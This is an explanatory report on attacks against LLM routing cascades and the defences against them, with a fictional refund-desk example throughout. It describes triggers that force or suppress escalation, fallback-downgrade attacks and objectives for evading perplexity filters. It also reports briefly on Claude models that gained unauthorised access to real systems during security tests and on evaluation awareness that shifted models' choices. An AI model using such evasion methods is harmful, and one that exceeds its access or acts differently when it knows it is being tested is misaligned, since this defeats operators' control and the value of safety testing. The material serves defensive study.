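Some upgrades have reduced resistance. *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, a blog post about the Opus 4.8 system card, reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts found a working injection against Opus 4.8 about 9.6% of the time, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI found that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the faster version did worse. Grading errors explained some of that drop, and the rest appeared to be a real decline on some requests about illicit activity. If a router switches between two versions of one model, an upgrade could therefore widen the gap in resistance between them.

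A model can also get better at resisting injections while refusing fewer harmful requests. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reported. But without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so the same willingness to help may explain both results.

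Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. That weakness would matter at the support desk, where a fraudster could claim that a manager had already approved the refund.

In other cases, the attacker uses the new ability itself. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, found that GPT-4 understood requests written in cipher and answered harmful ones that it would have refused in plain language. Weaker models often failed to follow the cipher. This particular trick is old, but a cheap model may still ignore a complicated attack because it can't follow the instructions.

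Tools give attackers another way to reach a model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. A model that only writes replies isn't exposed to attacks through tools and outside content. A model's skill can also make a successful attack more convincing, as when the deceived repair agent included the correct version number in its report.

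### What "less predictable" can mean

The claim that powerful models are less predictable can mean several things. The simplest is that the same input produces different behaviour each time. There is little sign that more capable models vary more in this way, and Biéchy and colleagues noted that newer reasoning models tend to repeat the same answer.

A more powerful model may also have more ways to pursue a goal, including some nobody planned for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. A fixed program or a weak model would probably have failed to gain access.

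In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. For a rarely used model, the most important difficulty is that tests are a weaker guide to how it will behave in service, because a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer to look for this in its models' internal workings during simulated scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 32% of scenarios for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of that.

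Other results suggest that stronger models are more dependable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it has been given. The model also had the best score of any on Anthropic's main alignment test, but that test uses simulated scenarios, and awareness of being tested affected about a third of them.

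There is therefore better evidence that powerful models are harder to test and monitor than that they behave more erratically. The first problem is serious enough for the shop, because its powerful model handles a small, odd selection of messages that ordinary tests cover badly, even when the model behaves the same way in both settings.

### Steering a query to the weaker model

An attacker who expects the weaker model to be easier to fool will try to keep a hostile input from reaching the powerful one. Shafran and colleagues suggested that steering harmful content away from the right model could help an attacker evade a filter, but left the idea for later work. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by searching for triggers that lower a router's score.

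They used the same four routers and two kinds of trigger as in their tests of forced escalation. The first two columns of figures show the share of mathematics problems bound for the powerful model that a trigger sent to the cheap model instead. The last two show how often the whole system gave a harmful answer to the 250 harmful prompts, before the attack and with the most effective trigger.

| Router | Problems moved, optimised trigger | Problems moved, readable trigger | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, best trigger |
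|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 94.8% | 77.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| BERT classifier | 74.2% | 38.8% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Similarity ranking | 71.4% | 17.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| LLM scorer | 10.4% | 29.8% | 40.4% | 50.8% |

Keeping queries from the powerful model was generally harder than forcing them to it. Across all the question sets, most success rates for keeping them away were below 60%, and none reached 100%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a trigger adds strange words, which make a query look more complex. Against the LLM scorer, an optimised trigger sometimes backfired. On multiple-choice exam questions, it cut the share of queries that went to the cheap model from 50% to 32.5%.

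Readable text avoids that problem, which may explain why it worked better than the optimised trigger on the LLM scorer. Zhang and colleagues also cite a reported case in which someone put a few ordinary words before a harmful query to GPT-5. The router then sent the query to a faster, less secure model, which answered it.

Adding a router caused a larger problem than the attack did, as the third column of figures shows. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, but with a router the rate was between 40% and 45%, even without a trigger. The thresholds sent half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral, and the average of the two models' rates is 43.2%.

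At a lower escalation rate, the attacker would hardly need a trigger. Suppose a system with these two models escalated only 5% of queries, and harmful prompts escalated as often as the rest. The expected rate of harmful answers would be

0.05 × 10.4% + 0.95 × 76% = 72.7%,

almost as high as the most successful attack achieved. A harmful message at the support desk goes to the cheap model unless something about it looks unusual, so for many attackers it is enough to write plainly.

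These models are old and the gap between them is unusually wide, though an operator could narrow it by choosing a more robust cheap model. Poisoned training data might suppress escalation more reliably than a trigger would. Lin and colleagues planted phrases that made a router call the powerful model, and the same method could in principle train it to choose the cheap one. Two-stage safety filters have the same weakness, since the second stage never receives what the first stage misses.

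### Causing a failure to get a weaker fallback

Attackers used failures to make systems switch to something weaker long before language models existed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on a version of the encryption protocol. In 2014, many browsers responded to a failed connection by trying again with an older version, because some old servers couldn't handle the new ones. That October, Google researchers Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz published POODLE, an attack that exploited this behaviour.

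The attacker needed some control over the network, for example by running a public Wi-Fi hotspot. They first blocked each attempt to connect with a modern version of the protocol until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which dated from 1996, even though the browser and the server both supported stronger encryption. A flaw in SSL 3.0 then let them recover a secret, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, by making the browser send many altered requests and watching which ones the server accepted. This took about 256 requests for each byte.

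Browser makers responded by switching off SSL 3.0. Engineers also added a signal that a browser sends whenever it retries with an older version. If a server receives this signal and supports a newer version, it refuses the connection because the earlier failure was suspicious.

A system of models has the same weakness if it lets the cheap model take over whenever the powerful one is unavailable. In the earlier example, the shop stopped escalating after 1,000 cases a day. A fraudster could use up that allowance with invented order numbers, then send the claim they wanted approved, knowing that the cheap model would decide it alone. The fraudster wouldn't need to control the network, because sending messages is enough to make the powerful model unavailable. The attack would work only if the cheap model could approve claims, either normally or when the powerful model was unavailable.

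Fable 5.1's fallback is a closer parallel, because an attacker could hide text about hacking in a file so that the classifier hands the session to Opus 4.8, and put the real injection after that text. Ordinary work can already trigger the classifier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. As paddo notes, the two share the same weights, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. Such interventions also hurt honest users, who sometimes get the weaker model for no good reason.

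The parallel with POODLE is inexact because SSL 3.0's only advantage was compatibility, whereas Opus 4.8 is the safer model to handle a user's request for an exploit. Falling back to it helps against that user but may hurt against an outsider's injection, and the classifier has to route both cases the same way.

### Multiplying chance by damage

The two worries fit into one comparison:

expected harm = chance of manipulation × damage if it succeeds.

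The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured. The last column assumes that the attacker makes ten independent attempts and needs only one to succeed.

| Model | Chance per attempt | Damage | Expected harm, one attempt | Expected harm, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Powerful model that can act | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Powerful model that only advises | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

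It is worse for a hostile input to reach the powerful model than to be kept from it, because the powerful model is fooled a quarter as often but does ten times the damage when it is fooled. If it did less than four times the damage, reaching it would be the better outcome. If it can only give advice, it is the safest of the three.

Repeated attempts reduce the powerful model's advantage in robustness. A single attempt is four times as likely to succeed against the cheap model as against the powerful one. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% against the cheap model and 65% against the powerful one, a ratio of about one and a half. The difference in the damage a successful attack can do stays the same. A support desk that lets a customer try a new story every day should therefore worry more about what its powerful model can do than a single test would suggest.

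These numbers also show which attack on the escalation decision is worth making. At a 5% escalation rate, a hostile message that nobody steers has an expected harm of

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.43.

An attacker who can always force escalation raises the expected harm of a message to 1.0. If the powerful model only advises, the expected harm is 0.385 when the attacker does not influence escalation, and forcing escalation would lower it. The attacker would therefore want to suppress escalation, but even suppressing it every time raises the expected harm only to 0.4.

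Restricting the powerful model to advice prevents harm only if nobody acts on bad advice. Suppose the cheap model controls the refund tool and follows the powerful model's advice 80% of the time. An attack on the powerful model then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8, nearly as much as if the powerful model controlled the tool itself. An attacker can also target the cheap model directly, with an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, the highest figure for a single attempt in any of these examples.

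What a model is allowed to do therefore matters as much as how capable it is. With access to the refund tool, the cheap model is four times as dangerous as the powerful one, and removing the tool cuts the harm from either model by a factor of ten. A model's resistance to manipulation depends mostly on its developer, but the shop decides which model can issue refunds and how large a refund can be before a person has to approve it.

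## How can such a system be tested and defended?

Operators should test the powerful model on the inputs that reach it, against attackers who adapt to the defences. Input filters stop familiar attacks, but most filters that researchers have tested either fail against an attacker who plans for them or interfere with many honest users. Limits on what the powerful model can do are a better foundation for defence, because they still apply after an attack has got past everything else.

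### Testing on the inputs that escalate

The shop should measure its powerful model on escalated messages, because selection makes them harder than average and more likely to be hostile. Suppose the model is right on 70% of them and the shop wants to measure this to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 323

escalated messages. It collects 500 a day, so one day is enough. A random sample of all traffic would need about 6,500 messages to include that many. Either way, the shop would have to add attacks of its own, because real ones are rare.

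The test should also include kinds of message that are new to the system. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers meant to pick the safest model for each request. They used published results for 44 models on 393 safety prompts in seven categories, and compared a router with the best single model. An operator has to choose that single model from training data alone, but some evaluators choose it after seeing the test results.

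When the researchers kept whole categories of prompts out of training, whether the router beat a single model depended on how that model was chosen. With two models to choose from, the router's rate of harmful answers was 3.6 points higher than that of the model chosen in hindsight, but 0.7 points lower than that of the model chosen from training data. With all 44 models, it was 8.2 points higher and 3.1 points lower, respectively. Choosing in hindsight reduced the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points on the unfamiliar categories, but by only 0.3 to 3 points when the researchers split the prompts at random. An operator who tested only on a random split would hardly notice the problem.

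Even a perfect router may do little against prompt injection. Bhatti and Vaddina also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come across injected instructions while using tools. A router that always chose the best model before the agent started would have reduced harm by at most two points. Few attacks succeeded on this benchmark anyway, and a router that reads only the user's request can't react to an injection that arrives later.

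### Attacking the trigger and the model together

Only a test of the complete attack shows how often it succeeds. Testing the trigger and the injection separately, then multiplying their success rates, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a trigger forces escalation 80% of the time and an injection sent straight to the powerful model works 10% of the time. The product is 8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on whether the two succeed on the same messages. The two can also interfere with each other, because odd text that causes escalation may make the powerful model more likely to reject the injection.

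Such a test can also reveal weaknesses that the powerful model doesn't have by itself. Sun and colleagues used their combined attack on the cheap model and its judge to get past safety training, and reported a 79% increase in success over attacking a powerful model alone.

Bhatti and Vaddina found a similar problem with defences that rely on a model noticing an injection. Their attacker tried several ways of presenting the same injection, picked the one that a model noticed least often, and then used it in fresh runs. The fresh runs matter because choosing the best attack after seeing all the results would exaggerate what an attacker can do. The attack lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 noticed the injection by 19.6 percentage points. The other models tested rarely noticed it to begin with, so their rates could not fall much.

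The researchers then estimated what would happen if the first model handed the task to another model whenever it noticed an injection. The same attack raised harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others, probably because it causes fewer handovers, which reduces harm when the fallback model is easier to fool than the first. An operator who measured only how often the first model noticed the injection would not know whether the attack raised or lowered harm.

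This attacker knew which model it faced, which is another reason to keep model names and routing scores out of responses.

### Filters that look for strange text

Many triggers are strings of unrelated tokens, so an obvious defence is to flag text that no customer would write. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They used GPT-2, an old model that needs little computing power. With a perplexity threshold of 55, the filter caught 97% of mathematics problems carrying a trigger for the similarity router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

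With a 3% false alarm rate, the shop would still flag about 300 messages a day from honest customers, alongside roughly ten hostile ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting flagged queries or sending them to the cheap model. The second option is better for honest customers, but it would let anyone suppress escalation by adding some gibberish to a message.

The filter then failed against an attacker who knew about it. Shafran and colleagues changed their search to maximise

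router's score − 0.01 × |trigger's perplexity − typical perplexity|,

which favours triggers about as surprising as an ordinary query. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the new attacks. Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem. On the mathematics problems, an attacked query had a higher perplexity than a normal one only 66% to 71% of the time, and on the other two question sets the figure was 50% to 55%, close to chance.

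Evading the filter made the triggers somewhat weaker. On exam questions, the share of the cheap model's queries that the triggers moved to the powerful model fell from 100% to 66% for the BERT classifier and from 90% to 59% for the similarity router. It fell by only four to six percentage points for the other two routers.

Shafran and colleagues also considered asking another language model to judge whether each query looks natural, or to rewrite it. They didn't test either, but expected the extra call to cost too much. At the shop, one more cheap-model call per message would raise the daily bill from $13.50 to $19.50. Rewriting could also damage the customer's question. An attacker can also optimise text to look natural to a language model.

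Sun and colleagues tested three filters that remove suspicious text from a query. One uses perplexity and another uses hand-written patterns. The third counts characters per token, because ordinary words usually make longer tokens than gibberish. The table shows results for the filters' lightest and strongest settings on the gold headlines, averaged over six versions of the attack.

| Filter | Attacks stopped, lightest | Benign inputs affected, lightest | Attacks stopped, strongest | Benign inputs affected, strongest |
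|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 16% | 6.6% | 61% | 24.8% |
| Hand-written patterns | 9% | 2.0% | 24% | 6.5% |
| Characters per token | 32% | 14.7% | 79% | 45.5% |

The most effective setting interferes with nearly half of all legitimate inputs, which is too many for a support desk. Sun and colleagues also did not design their attacks to evade the filters, so an attacker who did would probably do better.

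Adding random noise to the model's representation of the suspicious text helped even less. Under the attack that lowered accuracy most, the noise raised the cascade's accuracy from 23% to 29%, compared with 78% without an attack. On a set of legal sentences, the noise sometimes lowered accuracy, in one case from 57% to 45.5%.

### RerouteGuard

RerouteGuard, which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, learns to recognize triggers instead of measuring how unusual a text is. It checks each query before it reaches the router and blocks those it classifies as hostile.

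Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on simple questions. Without it, 86% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the router and how they made the trigger. Readable triggers are the main problem for perplexity filters. On open-ended questions, they raised average perplexity only from 49 to 52, while score-optimised triggers raised it to 331. A perplexity filter set to let every normal query through stopped none of the attacks that used readable triggers.

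Other existing defences did no better. When four routers voted, attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because the same triggers fooled most of the routers. Meta's Prompt Guard stopped most attacks but also flagged nearly all normal queries, and Meta's Llama Guard did about as well as guessing.

RerouteGuard uses a small language model trained to tell whether two queries are of the same kind (both normal or both attacked) or of different kinds. It compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if at least three of the comparisons come out as "different". This takes about 9 milliseconds, less than any of the routers needs.

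Comparing pairs made detection much more accurate. A version that judged each query alone worked well on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal exam questions and mathematics problems. The paired version was 99% to 100% accurate on all four test sets, and on the simple questions it reduced every attack's success rate to zero.

Results in real use are likely to be worse for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard on new triggers but made them with the same methods as the training triggers, so the near-perfect accuracy is for familiar types of attack. Second, RerouteGuard learned what normal queries look like from simple questions. Its accuracy on 11,421 hard questions was 96%, which suggests that it blocks about 4% of the customers who most need the powerful model, or about 20 people a day at the shop. The paper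 gives the average false alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another.

Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard against attackers who adapt to it. One attacker could see RerouteGuard's score and searched for triggers that fooled the router without raising that score. None of these attacks succeeded, compared with 80% to 100% without a defence. A more thorough search might do better, because this one scored each trigger on its own, without a query, and gave a fixed weight to avoiding detection. An attacker with full access to RerouteGuard's internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time.

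This is much better than the perplexity filter's result, and RerouteGuard is the most convincing of these text filters. But it can't help when an attacker asks a question that really is hard or makes a database lookup fail. Training the deferral rule itself to resist manipulation, as SARD does, has the same limitation, and so far it has worked only on images and tables of numbers.

A router can also take security into account when it chooses a model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built one that estimates the probability w that a query is security-sensitive, then scores each model by

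(1 − w) × usefulness + w × security.

The router compares models by a weighted average of usefulness and security, where w is the weight on security. Suppose the cheap model scores 0.80 for usefulness and 0.40 for security, and the powerful one scores 0.85 and 0.90. The powerful model leads by 0.07 when w = 0.05, which may not justify its price, and by 0.46 when w = 0.9. On security prompts from unfamiliar sources, this router closed 46% to 50% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one, compared with about 20% for a strong older router. But w depends on the text of the query, so an attacker could try to lower it by making a hostile query look ordinary.

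### Limits on use

A daily limit on calls to the powerful model caps spending, but an attacker can still use up calls that customers need. Suppose a larger shop allows 1,000 calls a day, 1,000 customers need one, and an attacker sends 9,000 other requests that would each trigger one. If the available calls go to requests at random, 10% of requests get one, so about 900 of the 1,000 customers go without.

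Separate limits for each user work better. If each account can escalate five times a day, an attacker with 20 accounts can force only 100 calls a day, and the shop can serve about 91% of real needs. Forcing 9,000 calls would take 1,800 accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open an account. Requiring a past order before a customer can escalate would force the attacker to buy something with each account, but it would also shut out new customers with real problems.

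Shafran and colleagues propose a gentler defense, in which the router adjusts the threshold for each user to keep that user's escalation rate steady. A user who suddenly sent many high-scoring messages would then need a higher score to reach the powerful model. They did not test this, and they note that the router would make poor decisions about new users until it had enough data. An attacker could keep the router from gathering that data by opening a new account for every query.

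Once someone reaches a limit, their refund claims should go to staff rather than the cheap model. An attacker would then gain nothing by using up the limit on purpose, but customers would wait longer.

### Watching the escalation rate

Sun and colleagues advise operators to monitor for abnormal escalation patterns, but did not test how well this works. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily messages has a 5% chance of escalating, independently of the others, the daily total averages 500 and stays within about 44 of that on 95% of days. An operator watching this total would notice at once if an attacker forced 100 extra calls in a day, but could not tell ten extra calls from normal variation.

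Adding up the excess calls over several days reveals smaller attacks. Thirty extra calls a day look like normal variation, but after ten days they add up to 300, and chance alone would rarely produce an excess of more than about 140. Statisticians call this kind of problem change-point detection. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) uses change-point methods to detect sudden changes in network traffic, and the same methods could track escalations.

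Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes. A faulty product or a delayed delivery van can double the number of hard messages without any attack. Monitoring individual customers has the same weakness, because an honest customer may send several hard messages in a row.

Given this uncertainty, a defender can respond to a suspected attack with a mild restriction. *NetFence* (2010), a design for protecting internet links from floods of traffic, starts limiting senders only when a link looks overloaded, and lifts the limits after the signs of attack have been gone for some time. An innocent surge of visitors can also trigger the limits, but in simulations this did little harm to legitimate senders. The shop could similarly introduce per-user limits only when escalations rise.

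If the shop resets its threshold every day to keep the rate at 5%, the rate will look normal during an attack, so the shop would have to watch for changes in the threshold.

### Random audits

Monitoring the rate is a poor way to find suppressed escalation, because a few missing calls leave almost no trace in the total. A random audit looks for them directly. The system sends a fixed share of all messages to the powerful model, whatever the trigger decides. If that share is a, the chance of auditing at least one of n suppressed messages is

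1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 1% and n = 300, the chance is 95%. An attacker can't improve these odds by studying the router, because the choice doesn't depend on the router's score.

An audit catches a suppressed message only if the powerful model recognises it. If the model recognises half of those it audits, the chance of catching at least one of 300 falls to 78%, and it would take about 600 suppressed messages to reach a 95% chance. At ten a day, that would take two months. Audits are therefore useful for discovering a repeated attack, but each message still has a 99% chance of not being audited.

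A 1% audit would raise the shop's daily bill by about $1.40, or roughly a tenth. The shop could get more from the same money by auditing large claims more often than small ones. Audits would also show what share of ordinary messages the cheap model gets wrong, which the shop can't learn from escalated messages alone.

Audited messages should go to a copy of the powerful model that can't issue refunds. Otherwise, an attacker who sent 300 messages without any trigger would have a 95% chance of reaching the refund tool through the audit.

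### Limiting what the powerful model can do

The shop could let the powerful model propose a refund and have a simple program decide whether to pay it. The program would check the shop's own records to confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid for it, and that it has not already been refunded. It would never read the customer's message, so an injection could not affect it directly.

The program could also enforce limits of $50 per refund and $500 a day in total, with staff approving anything beyond that. An attacker could then take at most $500 a day, whether 1% of attacks on the powerful model succeed or all of them do. An attacker could still use up the daily total and make honest customers wait for staff approval, but that is a much smaller problem than unlimited fraud.

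Some experimental evidence supports controls on actions. Bhatti and Vaddina tested four sets of rules on what an agent may do and recorded no successful attacks in the episodes they used. The rules may not fully explain this result, because the records are also consistent with the models having noticed the injections.

Related designs for industry follow the same principle. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, the model proposes an action and an independent program decides whether the action is eligible and, if not, reports the first check it failed. The framework is not a live safety control. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes checking an agent's changes to cloud systems before they take effect, but these checks can still be wrong about what a change means.

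Keeping outsiders' text away from the models that make decisions also helps. Pasquini and colleagues removed such text from telemetry, which stopped every attack in their tests. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest doing the same for the router, which would base its choice on trusted settings and records instead of the user's words. For example, the shop could escalate requests by order value, which a trigger in the user's message could not change. This is still a proposal, and routing by order value would miss a complicated problem with a cheap order.

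The powerful model needs to know what the customer's complaint is, but it doesn't have to read the original wording. A separate model with no tools could read the message and fill in a form with an order number, an amount and one of ten standard reasons, and the powerful model would see only the form. This would block hidden commands, because the form has nowhere to put one, but it would not stop a customer from lying about a broken vase.

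### A simpler fallback

The Simplex architecture is a long-established way for control engineers to use a powerful component they don't fully trust. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

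The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a delivery robot moves at speed v, brakes at rate b, and takes time t to switch controllers. It needs a distance of

vt + v² / (2b)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of half a second, that is 3 metres. If the robot gets that close to an obstacle, the monitor must hand control to the simple program that stops it.

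Calling a powerful model on unusual inputs hands control to the component that is harder to test, whereas Simplex, when something looks wrong, hands control to the component that engineers have verified. An attacker can therefore reach the more capable model by triggering a false alarm. Triggering one in Simplex can make the robot stop, which is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, but doesn't give the attacker access to a more capable controller.

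The simple controller is also more likely to work when the main one fails, because its design is different. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running copies of a learned component gives little protection, because the copies can share the same faults. A cheap and a powerful language model also often fail on the same inputs.

The shop can combine both ideas and still call the powerful model for difficult complaints, as long as a monitor checks each action the model proposes. If a check fails, a fixed program freezes the refund and passes the case to staff. The monitor doesn't need to see inside the powerful model, so this also works with a model that the shop rents from another company. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting what the learned controller may do, without having to prove that the controller is safe.

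In principle, the shop could then replace the powerful model without repeating its safety analysis. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), this holds only under certain conditions, and a common way of certifying such systems violates them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an operator can't assume a system is safe outside the conditions it was designed for, and needs a plan for responding to a monitor's alerts.

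Engineers have applied Simplex mainly to physical systems such as aircraft, spacecraft and robots, where they can often describe danger in terms of distance or speed. The shop can set some limits just as exactly, such as the maximum refund. But it has no formula for whether the vase arrived broken, so its monitor could also get that decision wrong.
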